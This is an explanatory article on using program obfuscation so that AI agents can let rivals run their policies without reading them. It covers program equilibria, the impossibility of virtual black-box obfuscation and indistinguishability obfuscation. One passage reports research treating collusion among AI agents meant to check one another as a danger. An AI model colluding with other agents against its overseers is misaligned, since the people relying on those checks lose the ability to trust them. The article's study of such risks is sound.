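# Program obfuscation as a way for AI agents to share code that a rival can run but not read

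## What does an agent gain and lose by showing its code to a rival?

Program obfuscation rewrites a computer program so that it computes the same results but its text is hard to understand. Software firms have long used rough forms of it to deter copying, and cryptographers have studied what it can achieve in principle since about 2000. A more recent idea is to apply it to AI agents, here meaning programs that choose actions for a person or an organisation. Game theorists have shown that two such agents can cooperate where they otherwise would not if each can inspect or run the other's program. But a rival with access to a program can also search it for weaknesses. Obfuscation might let the rival run an agent's policy (the rule that turns its observations into actions) without being able to read it.

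### A game between programs

The standard test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld described in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, two strangers each choose once whether to raise their own payoff by 1 ("defect") or the other's by 3 ("cooperate").

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
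| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3 for each | 0 for player 1, 4 for player 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4 for player 1, 0 for player 2 | 1 for each |

Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

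In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other player's program as input and outputs an action. If the programs are *p*₁ and *p*₂, player 1's action is *p*₁(*p*₂), player 2's action is *p*₂(*p*₁), and the table gives the payoffs. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that neither player would earn more by submitting a different program. The definition requires programs that always reach a decision, so Tennenholtz used a simple language without loops.

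Programs that ignore their input change nothing. The interesting ones rely on a point that Tennenholtz traced to John von Neumann: a program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file, and another program can read that file. The simplest example is the program that LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call CliqueBot. Its rule is "cooperate if your code equals mine, otherwise defect". (A program that refers to its own text sounds circular, but programmers know how to write programs that reproduce themselves, called quines, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) relies on them for the case in which a program has no direct access to its own code.)

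If both players submit CliqueBot, the codes match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If player 2 submits any other program instead, player 1's CliqueBot defects, and player 2 gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Both are worse than 3, so player 2 has no reason to switch, and by symmetry neither does player 1. CliqueBot also never cooperates with a program that defects, because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which cooperates back.

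Two people described this program before Tennenholtz did. Preston McAfee described it in 1984, and Howard wrote a version in BASIC in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). LaVictoire and colleagues also point to Ken Binmore, who in 1987 imagined players exchanging their code before play but still thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. Ariel Rubinstein also wrote about this setting in 1998.

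However, CliqueBot is very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes two CliqueBots defect against each other. Oesterheld's example is a programmer who writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". This is the same rule in different words, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. Later designs therefore look at what the opponent's program does, either by running it (simulation-based programs) or by searching for a proof of its action (proof-based programs).

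Tennenholtz's more general result is a folk theorem, which is economists' term for a result about the full range of outcomes that conditional threats can support. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer restate it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some choice of strategies produces them, where players may randomise but must do so independently. They are individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, because the worst an opponent can do is defect, and the best reply to defection earns 1.

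The proof uses a more elaborate version of CliqueBot. All players submit the same program, which lists agreed actions and punishments. If all the submitted programs match, each player carries out its agreed action. If one player's program differs, the others punish that player by holding it to the lowest payoff they can force on it.

Open code makes it possible for both players to get 3, but doesn't guarantee it, because the theorem also covers poor bargains. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the full cooperator expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the other expects 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Both are above the 1 that a player can get when punished, so the arrangement is stable. The less generous player could cut its cooperation to one time in three before the other's expected payoff fell to 1. Below that rate, the full cooperator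 would do better to defect and take the punishment.

### What sealed code costs

If the players seal their code so that a rival can neither read nor run it, these equilibria disappear. However much a program computes, it has no information about the opponent to react to, so choosing a program is the same as choosing an action in the original game.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise version of this argument that also covers partial secrecy. In its model, a program receives a belief about its opponent, which is a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted. A "transparency map" fixes how much that belief reveals. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always replace its program with one that takes any action it likes without changing the opponent's belief.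 If both players have them, the pure program equilibria (those in which neither player randomises over programs) lead to exactly the same outcomes as the original game's pure Nash equilibria, because a program can reward or punish only what it can detect.

In the extreme case, both agents seal their code, and each gets a payoff of 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma instead of 3. Two agents that each publish half of their code also gain nothing if each can still change its action in the unpublished half.

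In experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that could be sustained in equilibrium and the amount that emerged in a model population where higher-earning programs spread. They leave open whether more transparency always helps, since it changes the inputs that programs receive and so may change their behavior. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium at every level of transparency. Duclaux and colleagues also regard cooperation between AI agents mainly as a danger, because agents whose job is to check one another can collude against the people relying on the checks. Someone designing such a system may want the agents to know less about each other.

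### What open code costs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's code holds no secret worth stealing, but code for responding to threats can. A reasonable policy for threats includes a concession threshold, a level of harm above which the agent yields. Many people hold that one should never give in to a threat, because a refusal may hurt at the time but a reputation for refusing means fewer threats later. Yet hardly anyone would follow this rule however great the harm. If somebody who could plausibly destroy the planet demanded £100, it would be sensible to pay. Allowing this exception does little harm as long as very large threats are difficult or take many resources to make, and are therefore rare.

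An agent does best with a finite threshold that everyone else believes is infinite. It then attracts no threats, and it can still give way if an enormous one arrives anyway. Open code rules this out. Suppose the code sets the threshold at 50 on some scale of harm. A rival that has to guess the number might prepare a threat of 30 and waste its effort, but one that has read the code can prepare a threat of 51 and succeed at the first attempt.

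An intelligent rival may well doubt that an agent's threshold is infinite, since every agent has a reason to claim that it is. The real threshold is still worth hiding, because even a rival who is certain that one exists has to find out where it lies. If an agent deliberates for a fixed number of steps before it acts, that number is sensitive too, because a rival who knows it can construct a situation just complicated enough to exhaust it.

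Fear of exposure can also prevent the cooperation that openness was supposed to bring. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries in dispute over territory. Country 1 offers a split without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could reveal this by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would then gain from a sneak attack, which it would not otherwise risk because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. So a strong country 2 refuses inspection, and if country 1 thought a strong army unlikely enough, it offers too little and the two go to war. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a commitment device that discloses such private facts only to a counterpart with a suitable device of its own. The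 devices still have to respond to one another, so this remedy does not by itself protect a secret in the device's own code.

In some settings, an agent gains little by showing its code. Oesterheld observes that trading firms already let programs play against each other but keep those programs hidden, because trading is close to zero-sum.

### Between open and sealed

In arrangements between open and sealed code, a rival can run a program but is not given its readable text.

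| Level of access | Can the rival read the code? | Can the rival run it? | Who controls the runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open code | Yes | Yes, in full | The rival |
| Runnable copy | Not if obfuscation succeeds | Yes, offline, on any input, without limit | The rival |
| Hosted access | No | Only by sending queries to the owner | The owner, who can count, log or refuse them |
| Sealed code | No | No | The owner |

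Customers who query a language model on its developer's servers have hosted access. If the developer gave them the model's files, they would have a runnable copy, and the developer would no longer know what they tried on it. In cryptography, black-box access (or oracle access) means seeing a program's outputs on chosen inputs and nothing else. The term describes what the rival learns, regardless of where the program runs, so hosted access can provide it, and so would a runnable copy whose code revealed nothing beyond its outputs.

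An obfuscator is a compiler meant to produce such copies. It turns a program into another that computes the same function but that ideally nobody can understand. In the threat example, the rival would have a working copy of the agent. It could feed in its own program, or a description of an offer, and see which action came out, but it would not find the number 50 by inspecting the code. It might still find the number by trying one threat after another, and an obfuscator that preserves the program's behaviour cannot prevent that. Other candidates for the middle ground include encrypted inspection, in which the rival tests code that it never sees in readable form.

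Few works cover both obfuscation and program games. Most work on program games assumes fully open code, and most cryptographers who study obfuscation don't consider program games.

### Four terms from cryptography

Cryptographers usually state results about obfuscation for *circuits*. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates, each computing an operation such as AND, OR or NOT on one or two bits. Bits flow from input to output without looping back, so each gate is used once. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Any program with a fixed input length and a limit on its running time can be unrolled into a circuit. For example, a loop that runs a hundred times becomes a hundred copies of its body. Circuits can range in size from a few gates for the test "is this threat greater than 50?" to an enormous number for a large neural network.

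No useful code is safe from a rival with unlimited computing time, so cryptographers consider only rivals that work in *polynomial time*. They fix a security parameter *λ*, which one can think of as the length of a secret key in bits. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of *λ*, such as *λ*³. At *λ* = 128, *λ*³ is about two million steps, while trying every 128-bit key would take up to 2¹²⁸ steps, a number with 39 digits.

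Even a limited rival may guess a secret by luck, so a definition of security has to allow for that. A probability is *negligible* if, as *λ* grows, it eventually falls below 1/*λ*ᶜ for every fixed power *c*. The chance of guessing a random key in one attempt, 1/2^*λ*, is negligible. A chance of 1/*λ*¹⁰ is too large to qualify, because a rival could probably succeed by making *λ*¹⁰ attempts, which is a polynomial number. A negligible chance stays negligible even if the rival repeats the attack a polynomial number of times.

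A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Given *f*(*x*) for a randomly chosen *x*, every polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes, which is quick, while nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, since a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. But nearly all modern cryptography assumes that they exist.

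A password check shows how such a function can hide a value inside readable code. The program stores *f*(password), applies *f* to whatever the user types, and compares the two results. Someone who reads the program sees the stored value but cannot work out the password from it, provided that the password is long and random. This method fails for the concession threshold for two reasons. If the threshold is a whole number between 1 and 1,000, a reader can compute *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on until one matches the stored value. The agent also has to determine whether a threat is larger than 50, and comparing values of *f* shows only whether two numbers are equal. To hide a policy, an obfuscator therefore has to conceal the computation itself.

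## Why can no general method turn a program into a perfect black box?

An ideal obfuscator would produce runnable copies of programs that reveal nothing beyond their outputs. Cryptographers call this virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) mentions agents that take part in electronic auctions for their owners as one possible use. But Barak and six colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve VBB obfuscation for every program. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) contains the full version of their proof.

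### What a virtual black box has to hide

No obfuscator can hide what a program's outputs reveal. Barak's example is a program that outputs its author's credit card number on input 0. Anyone who runs it on 0 gets the number, however scrambled the code is. If the number appears only in a comment, which has no effect on what the program does, the obfuscated version should not reveal it. Under VBB obfuscation, the obfuscated code may reveal only what someone could learn by querying the program.

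For circuits, Barak and colleagues define an obfuscator as an algorithm *O* that meets three conditions. For every circuit *C*, the new circuit *O*(*C*) computes the same function as *C*. It is also at most polynomially larger than *C*. (Without a size limit, a table of all inputs and outputs would do, but for 128-bit inputs it would have 2¹²⁸ rows.) The remaining condition concerns security. For every polynomial-time algorithm *A* there must be a polynomial-time algorithm *S* such that, for every circuit *C*,

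Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*)) = 1] ≈ Pr[*S*^*C* = 1],

where "≈" means that the difference is negligible in the size of *C*.

*A* is whatever the rival does with the obfuscated code. It outputs a single bit, which can stand for the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "is this agent's concession threshold above 50?" *S*, called the simulator, has to produce the same answer without the code. The superscript means that *S* can send inputs to *C* and see the outputs, and it also receives the size of *C*. If *S* outputs 1 about as often as *A* does, then having the code made no difference to the answer. The simulator is only used in proofs, so nobody needs to run it.

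Each method the rival might use can have its own simulator, but that simulator must work for every circuit.

The definition limits the rival to one bit because, if *A* could produce longer outputs, it could output the obfuscated program itself. No simulator could match that for a function that is hard to learn from queries, so the definition would fail for an uninteresting reason. Barak and colleagues chose the weakest version they could, so that their impossibility result also covers the stronger ones.

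When a program's running time varies with its input, a rival with the code can count the steps it takes on each one. Barak and colleagues let the simulator learn this number too, so even a VBB obfuscator would not hide how long an agent takes to reach a decision. Circuits don't have this problem, because evaluating a given circuit takes the same number of gates on every input.

### A pair of programs that no obfuscator can protect

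The proof starts with two programs. Choose two random secrets, *α* and *β*, of 128 bits each.

- Program *C* outputs *β* on input *α*, and a string of zeros on every other input.
- Program *D* takes another program as its input and runs it on *α*. It outputs 1 if the result is *β*, and 0 otherwise. Since some programs never stop, *D* gives up after a fixed number of steps and outputs 0.

Suppose that a rival holds obfuscated versions of both, *C*′ and *D*′. It cannot read either of them, but it can give the file *C*′ to *D*′ as input. *D*′ computes the same function as *D*, so its output depends on what *C*′ does on *α*. *C*′ computes the same function as *C*, so on *α* it produces *β*. *D*′ therefore outputs 1. (The limit on slowdown is needed here, because it guarantees that *C*′ finishes before *D*′ gives up.)

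This does not yet contradict the definition, because a simulator that always outputs 1 would match the rival perfectly. To rule out that simulator, Barak and colleagues compare *C* with a program *Z* that outputs zeros on every input. If the rival receives obfuscated versions of *Z* and *D* and runs the second on the first, it gets 0 unless *β* is all zeros. The rival's method therefore distinguishes *C* from *Z* almost perfectly. Since a single simulator has to work for all programs, it must also output 1 for *C* and 0 for *Z*.

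With queries alone, it almost never can. *C* and *Z* differ on one input out of 2¹²⁸, so a query to the first program has a chance of 1/2¹²⁸ of exposing the difference. Querying *D* is no better. The simulator would have to submit a program that turns the unknown *α* into the unknown *β*, and any program it writes has a chance of 1/2¹²⁸ of doing so. With a million queries to each program, the total chance of a lucky guess is at most about

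2 × 10⁶ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 6 × 10⁻³³.

Otherwise, the simulator receives only zeros in both cases and has no basis for answering differently. No simulator matches the rival, so no obfuscator can give VBB security for every pair of programs.

The simulator can query both *C* and *D*, but it can't do what the rival did because it has no file to submit to *D*. To write a program that behaves like *C*, it would need to know *α* and *β*. The rival doesn't know them either, but it has a short piece of code that contains them and can submit that code as input. According to Barak and colleagues, all their impossibility proofs rely on this difference between having a program and only being able to query it.

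### From a pair to a single program

An agent would normally hand over one program, so the proof also has to work for a single program. Barak and colleagues merge *C* and *D* into one program that behaves like *C* when an extra input bit is 0 and like *D* when it is 1. A rival who can only query the merged program learns the same things as one who can query *C* and *D* separately. But a rival with the code can fix the bit at 0 and then at 1 to recover working versions of *C* and *D*, and run one on the other as before.

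Block (2026), in the lecture *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, gives a more compact version with a third random secret, *γ*. His program *P* follows three rules:

- On input *α*, output *β*.
- On an input that is itself a program and turns *α* into *β*, output *γ*.
- On anything else, output an error symbol.

The rival can run any obfuscated version *P*′ on its own code. Because *P*′ turns *α* into *β*, as *P* does, it satisfies the second rule, so *P*′(*P*′) = *γ*. The rival gets the secret in one run without understanding the code. Someone who can only make *q* queries has a probability of at most 2*q*/2^*λ* of seeing anything other than the error symbol, where *λ* is the length of each secret in bits. For 128-bit secrets and a million queries, this bound is again about 6 × 10⁻³³.

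### Why circuits need a different construction

The argument so far relies on a program being able to take an input of any length, including its own code, but a circuit has a fixed number of input bits. Suppose the rival extracts versions of *C* and *D*, called *C*′ and *D*′, from one obfuscated circuit. Both are about as large as the whole circuit, so *C*′ is too long to fit into the input of *D*′. Giving *D* a wider input doesn't help, because that makes the whole circuit larger, and *C*′ grows with it.

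Barak and colleagues solve this by letting the rival submit *C*′ one gate at a time. Their new *D* contains a secret encryption key, which it uses to encrypt the bits of *α* and give them to the rival. Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, such as AND, it returns the encrypted result. Given a full string of encrypted bits, it outputs *α* if they decrypt to *β*.

A rival that holds *C*′ first collects the encrypted bits of *α*. It then follows the wiring of *C*′ from gate to gate, using *D* to compute the encrypted output of each. At the end it has an encrypted copy of *β*, which it cannot read. It submits this copy and receives *α*. Each request is short, so the size of *C*′ no longer matters.

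Someone with only query access can also get the encrypted bits and combine them however they like. But without the circuit's wiring to follow, they don't know which combinations lead to *β*, and the encryption hides *α*. Block's version uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets the rival compute on encrypted bits without help from the circuit.

The circuit proof by Barak and colleagues needs a secure encryption scheme, which exists if one-way functions do. For obfuscators that run in polynomial time, the result holds without assuming that one-way functions exist. An efficient VBB obfuscator for all circuits would itself provide a one-way function, because it could turn a secret into code from which nobody can recover the secret. The proof would then apply, so no such obfuscator can exist.

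### How far the impossibility extends

Barak and colleagues also construct a family of circuits whose original source code a rival can quickly rebuild in full from any program that computes the same function. But with queries alone, the rival cannot even tell a certain part of that code from random bits. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or makes occasional errors, as long as the program it produces is right on each input with high probability.

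Restricting obfuscation to simple circuits does not help much either. Under common assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, the counterexample exists even among constant-depth threshold circuits, where each gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1 and the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) extends the result to quantum obfuscators, which turn an ordinary circuit into a quantum state.

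The definition used so far also ignores the fact that a rival usually knows more than the obfuscated code. It may have seen the agent act before, or hold an obfuscated version of last month's policy. *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2005) adds such knowledge to the definition by giving the rival and the simulator the same extra information. In one of its examples, Alice gives her assistant Bob a program that decrypts only her emails about travel, and a month later another that decrypts only those about recruitment. Both programs contain the same key, and Alice needs each to stay secure when Bob also has the other.

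With this stronger requirement, the impossible cases include programs that people actually use. Goldwasser and Kalai work with functions of high *pseudo-entropy*. Roughly, such a function has a list of inputs on which its outputs look so random that nobody could compress them into a short program using queries alone. Pseudo-random functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key, have this property. So do secure encryption schemes and many digital signature schemes, if they draw their random choices from a pseudo-random function.

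The proof again gives one program to another as input. The rival's extra information is a second program that contains a secret bit and releases it only when given a short program that produces the right outputs on the list. The obfuscated code is such a program, so a rival that has it can submit it and get the bit. A simulator can look up every output on the list, but it cannot compress them into a program short enough to submit.

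This argument works only if the second program keeps its own secret, so the result Goldwasser and Kalai proved is conditional. If obfuscators can protect programs like the second one, they cannot protect any class of functions with high pseudo-entropy. Goldwasser and Kalai also proved, without this condition, that obfuscators cannot protect a narrower class of programs, which give an output only to users who supply the solution to a certain kind of puzzle. In that case, the extra information does not depend on the obfuscated program.

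Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, extended the unconditional result to all functions with high pseudo-entropy, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This weaker kind of obfuscation only hides which of two equally large programs that compute the same function was obfuscated. Evidence that it exists is therefore evidence against VBB for these functions.

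The original definition requires that a simulator exist for every rival, but it does not require a way to find it. A rival might therefore extract a secret in practice while nobody could turn its method into one that uses only queries. Requiring a *universal simulator*, which takes any rival's code as input and imitates that rival, would close this gap. Bitansky and colleagues prove that this requirement is equivalent to requiring security against extra information, because one can write extra information into a rival's code and can also treat the code itself as extra information. The impossibility results for extra information therefore apply to universal simulators as well.

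An agent's policy can fall into the affected class even if it contains no encryption. Suppose an agent decides when to bluff using a pseudo-random function of what it observes. Its actions then look random on a long list of situations, and nobody could compress them without the key. We can infer from these results that no obfuscator could give such a policy VBB security against rivals with extra information. The agent's owner would lose the general guarantee, but this would not give the rival a way to predict the bluffs. The proofs use specially constructed extra information, and in the version where that information is independent of the policy, the rival learns a scrambled value of no obvious use.

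### Programs that an obfuscator can protect

For some programs, VBB obfuscation is possible but pointless. If a rival can work out a function exactly from a modest number of queries, an obfuscator can do the same and publish the result. Barak and colleagues point out that this satisfies even the strictest definitions, because the published code reveals nothing that queries would not. The simplest concession policy, "yield if the threat is greater than 50", is one such program. If the threshold is a whole number between 1 and 1,000, a rival can find it with ten well-chosen queries, since each one can halve the range.

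Password checks are a more useful case. Cryptographers call them *point functions* because they output 1 at a single point (the password) and 0 everywhere else. Queries reveal almost nothing about a long random password, so an obfuscator has a secret to protect.

The method from the previous section, which stores *f*(password) for a one-way function *f*, does not quite meet the VBB standard. A one-way function makes it hard to find a complete input, but it could still reveal half of the password's bits, which a simulator that can only make guesses could not obtain. Goldwasser and Kalai credit Canetti (1997) and Wee (2005) with obfuscators that avoid such leaks. Canetti's relies on a strong version of a standard assumption that certain algebraic problems are hard, and it remains secure when the rival has some extra information. Wee's probably does not remain secure if that information depends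 on the password. Both meet a slightly weaker standard than VBB, in which the gap between rival and simulator can be made smaller than any chosen 1/polynomial but need not be negligible.

Later work broadened the class a little. *On White-box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (2008) describes an obfuscator by Canetti and Dakdouk for "digital lockers", which output a longer message when the user enters the right password. Cryptographers have since found obfuscators for *compute-and-compare* programs, which run a computation on the input and check whether the result equals a hidden value. An agent could use such tools to protect a rule like "if the other side presents this 128-bit token, make this offer."

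Even with these methods, an owner who releases several obfuscated programs that share a secret cannot assume the set is safe because each program is safe on its own. The impossibility proof gives an example. Its program *C* is a digital locker, with *α* as the password and *β* as the message. *D* is a compute-and-compare program that runs the submitted program on *α* and compares the result with *β*. The known methods could plausibly protect either program on its own, as long as the secrets are random, but no obfuscator can protect the two together.

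### A program-game agent with the same flaw

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". They also built the flaw into useful tools, but the results look no more natural. For instance, they modify a secure signature scheme so that each signature also includes an output of an unobfuscatable program and the signing key, masked with a secret from that program. The signatures alone reveal nothing about the key, but any working copy of the signing code lets its holder rebuild the unobfuscatable program, remove the mask and read the key. This proves that no general method can make every signing program safe to publish, though an honest programmer would have no reason to write this one.

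Few applications take a program as input and run it on a secret string, so it is reasonable to conclude that most software is not at risk. In a program game, though, each player's action is by definition the result of running its program on the other player's program.

The following example is invented and adapts Block's program *P*. An organisation has several agents, written by different programmers, which should cooperate with each other and defect against outsiders. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, would not work because the agents' code differs. The programmers therefore agree on a secret challenge *α* and a secret reply *β*, each a random string of 128 bits. They also want the agents to share their concession thresholds with teammates, so that the agents can plan for threats together. In this variant of the game, a program can send a message along with its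 action.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| The challenge *α* | The reply *β* |
| A program that answers *α* with *β* within a fixed number of steps | "Cooperate", plus the agent's concession threshold |
| Anything else | "Defect" |

When two teammates meet in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each runs the other on *α*, sees *β*, and cooperates, so each gets a payoff of 3. An outsider's program gives the wrong reply, so the teammate defects. With open code this would fail, because a rival could read *α* and *β* and copy them into its own program. The organisation therefore obfuscates its agents before letting anyone run them.

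A rival with a runnable copy can run it on the copy's own code. That code answers *α* with *β*, so it passes the test, and the copy returns the output reserved for teammates, "cooperate" and a threshold of 50. A rival with only query access would see "defect" on every one of a million queries, except with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³.

The rival can also exploit the copy in the game itself, without learning either secret. It writes a program that contains the copy, passes any 128-bit input to it, and defects on any longer input. When the organisation's agent tests this program on *α*, the copy supplies *β*, and the agent cooperates. The rival's program then receives the agent's code, which is longer than 128 bits, and defects, so the rival gets 4 and the agent gets 0.

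No obfuscator could prevent these attacks, because they use only the agent's behavior, which an obfuscator has to preserve. Hosted access would prevent them if the owner ran submitted programs without a network connection. Otherwise, a rival could submit a program that forwards *α* to the hosted agent and returns the agent's reply.

The programmers could remove the part that discloses the threshold. A rival who ran the copy on itself would then learn only that it cooperates with itself, which the rival might have guessed anyway. The forgery would still work, since it depends only on the secret reply. The weakness comes from using a secret to identify teammates while giving outsiders a working program that contains the secret.

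A simple concession policy does not have this weakness. Its input is the size of a threat, so a rival cannot feed it a program. An agent that tests its opponents on hidden cases and trusts those that answer correctly is closer to the illustration, since a runnable copy of the agent may well pass the agent's own test. The proof also needs a secret input that queries would almost never hit, so running an opponent's program does not create the problem by itself.

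Most policies an owner might want to hide fall between these cases. They are too complicated for a rival to learn exactly from a few queries, but they are neither password checks nor known counterexamples. Bitansky and colleagues wrote in 2014 that cryptographers still did not understand well which programs VBB obfuscation can protect. An owner who wants VBB security therefore needs a proof for the particular policy, and the proof has to account for whatever else the rival knows, including other versions of the policy the owner has released.

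## What does indistinguishability obfuscation hide, and what does it leave visible?

In the paper that ruled out a general VBB obfuscator, Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). VBB obfuscation requires that the obfuscated code reveal no more than querying the program would. iO requires only that, when two programs of equal size compute the same function, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. No known proof rules iO out, and Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, describe a construction that rests on well-studied assumptions. An agent's owner could therefore, in principle, apply iO to any policy, though how much this protects depends on what the owner wants to hide.

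### Two programs for one function

Jain, Lin and Sahai start from the polynomial (*x* + *y*)¹⁶ − (*x* − *y*)¹⁶. Multiplied out, it is a sum of eight terms that begins with 32*x*¹⁵*y*. With squares instead of sixteenth powers, the same thing fits on one line:

(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)² = 4*xy*.

A program that follows the left side and a program that follows the right side give the same answer on every input. Someone who reads the code can see which formula the programmer chose, although no output depends on it.

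One way to hide the choice would be to convert every program into a standard form, such as the multiplied-out polynomial, before publishing it, so that both versions become the same text. But for polynomials in many variables, the standard form can be exponentially longer than the original, and is often too long to write down. An indistinguishability obfuscator is meant to produce a weaker substitute, which Jain, Lin and Sahai call a pseudo-canonical form. The two results may differ as texts, but no efficient algorithm can tell which original each came from.

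As with VBB, the obfuscator *O* has to preserve the function and may make the circuit only polynomially larger. The security condition is that for every polynomial-time algorithm *A* there is a negligible function *ε* such that, for any two circuits *C*₁ and *C*₂ that have the same size *k* and compute the same function,

|Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*₁)) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*₂)) = 1]| ≤ *ε*(*k*).

One can picture the security of indistinguishability obfuscation as a game. The rival writes two circuits that compute the same function and pads the smaller one with useless gates until their sizes match. A referee picks one by coin toss, obfuscates it and hands over the result. Although the rival knows both sources in full, its chance of guessing which one was picked should be only negligibly above 1/2.

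An indistinguishability obfuscator is easy to construct if computing time is unlimited. Barak and colleagues let *O*(*C*) be the first circuit, in dictionary order, among all circuits of the same size as *C* that compute the same function. Equivalent circuits of equal size then have identical obfuscations, so the rival can only guess which one was obfuscated. The search takes far too long to be practical, but it shows that the definition is not contradictory.

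### Why the counterexample does not apply

Block's program *P*, from the previous section, releases a secret *γ* when someone runs it on its own code. Suppose a programmer rewrites *P* as an equivalent program *Q* of the same size. *Q* also answers *α* with *β*, so running *Q* on its own code gives *γ* as well. A rival with an obfuscated version of either program can get *γ*, but this doesn't help the rival tell which program the referee obfuscated. iO allows this leak because it is the same for both programs.

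The impossibility proof also relied on comparing program *C*, which outputs *β* on input *α*, with program *Z*, which outputs zeros everywhere. The two programs compute different functions, so the definition of iO does not require their obfuscations to look alike. Barak and colleagues' other example was a family of circuits whose source code a rival can rebuild from any equivalent program. For that family, an obfuscator that printed the source code would satisfy the definition of iO.

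The impossibility result does not apply to iO because iO permits the leak. The team agents in the previous section, which recognise one another by a secret challenge and reply, would be as easy to fool after obfuscation with iO as before.

### The best that any obfuscator can do

The definition of iO doesn't mention secrets, which makes it hard to see what an owner gets from it. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, gave it a more useful reading. They call an obfuscator best-possible if the obfuscated program leaks no more than any other program of the same size and function. Formally, for every polynomial-size learner *L* there must be a polynomial-size simulator *S* such that, for any two circuits *C*₁ and *C*₂ of equal size that compute the same function,

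*L*(*O*(*C*₁)) ≈ *S*(*C*₂),

where "≈" now means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two outputs apart. *L* stands for whatever the rival extracts from the obfuscated program. In the VBB definition, the simulator had only query access. Here it receives the full text of some equivalent program, and it has to do its work whichever equivalent program that is. Anything the rival can extract from the obfuscated policy, it could therefore have extracted from every other implementation of that size.

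For obfuscators that run in polynomial time, best-possible obfuscation and iO are equivalent. To show that iO implies best-possible obfuscation, let the simulator *S* obfuscate *C*₂ and run *L* on the result. If *L* behaved noticeably differently on *O*(*C*₁) and *O*(*C*₂), its output would distinguish the two obfuscated circuits, which iO rules out. Conversely, best-possible obfuscation makes both *O*(*C*₁) and *O*(*C*₂) indistinguishable from the output of *S* on *C*₂, so they are indistinguishable from each other.

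This means an owner can use iO to match another obfuscator's protection without having that obfuscator. Suppose a policy has one million gates, and some obfuscator *B*, perhaps one that nobody has invented yet, could protect it well with a program of five million gates. The owner pads the policy with useless gates to five million and applies iO. The padded policy and *B*'s output have the same size and function, so their iO versions are indistinguishable. Anybody with *B*'s output could apply iO to it without seeing the original policy, so a rival learns no more from the owner's program than from *B*'s output.

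The same holds if *B* is a VBB obfuscator for this particular policy. An owner who uses iO with enough padding therefore gets VBB security whenever it is achievable within that size. But it is often unknown whether it is achievable for a given policy, and the owner may have no way to find out.

Best-possible obfuscation can still hide very little. Goldwasser and Rothblum show this with ordered decision diagrams, flowcharts that read the input bits once, in a fixed order, and branch on each. Every such diagram has a unique smallest equivalent, which a computer can find quickly. Publishing this smallest diagram is perfect best-possible obfuscation among diagrams, because all equivalent diagrams reduce to the same one. But if the diagram checks a password, its smallest form has a single path to "accept", and the branches along it spell out the password. Every other diagram for this check also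 reveals the password, since a reader can reduce it to the smallest form.

### When is a secret protected?

An obfuscated policy is itself one of the programs that compute the policy, so it gives away any secret that every such program gives away. iO does protect a secret if at least one equivalent program of the right size doesn't reveal it. That program may contain the secret, but only in a form from which nobody can feasibly extract it, such as the value *f*(password) in a well-designed password check.

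The owner doesn't need to know such a clean program, which only has to exist and fit within the padded size. This makes iO useful, because an owner who did know the clean program could publish it unobfuscated. Suppose an owner has a general-purpose negotiating program and wants to release a version that only buys land. Cutting out everything else by hand would be slow and might introduce errors. With iO, the owner can block the other functions at the program's input and obfuscate the whole. A rival then learns no more than if a programmer had removed the unused code.

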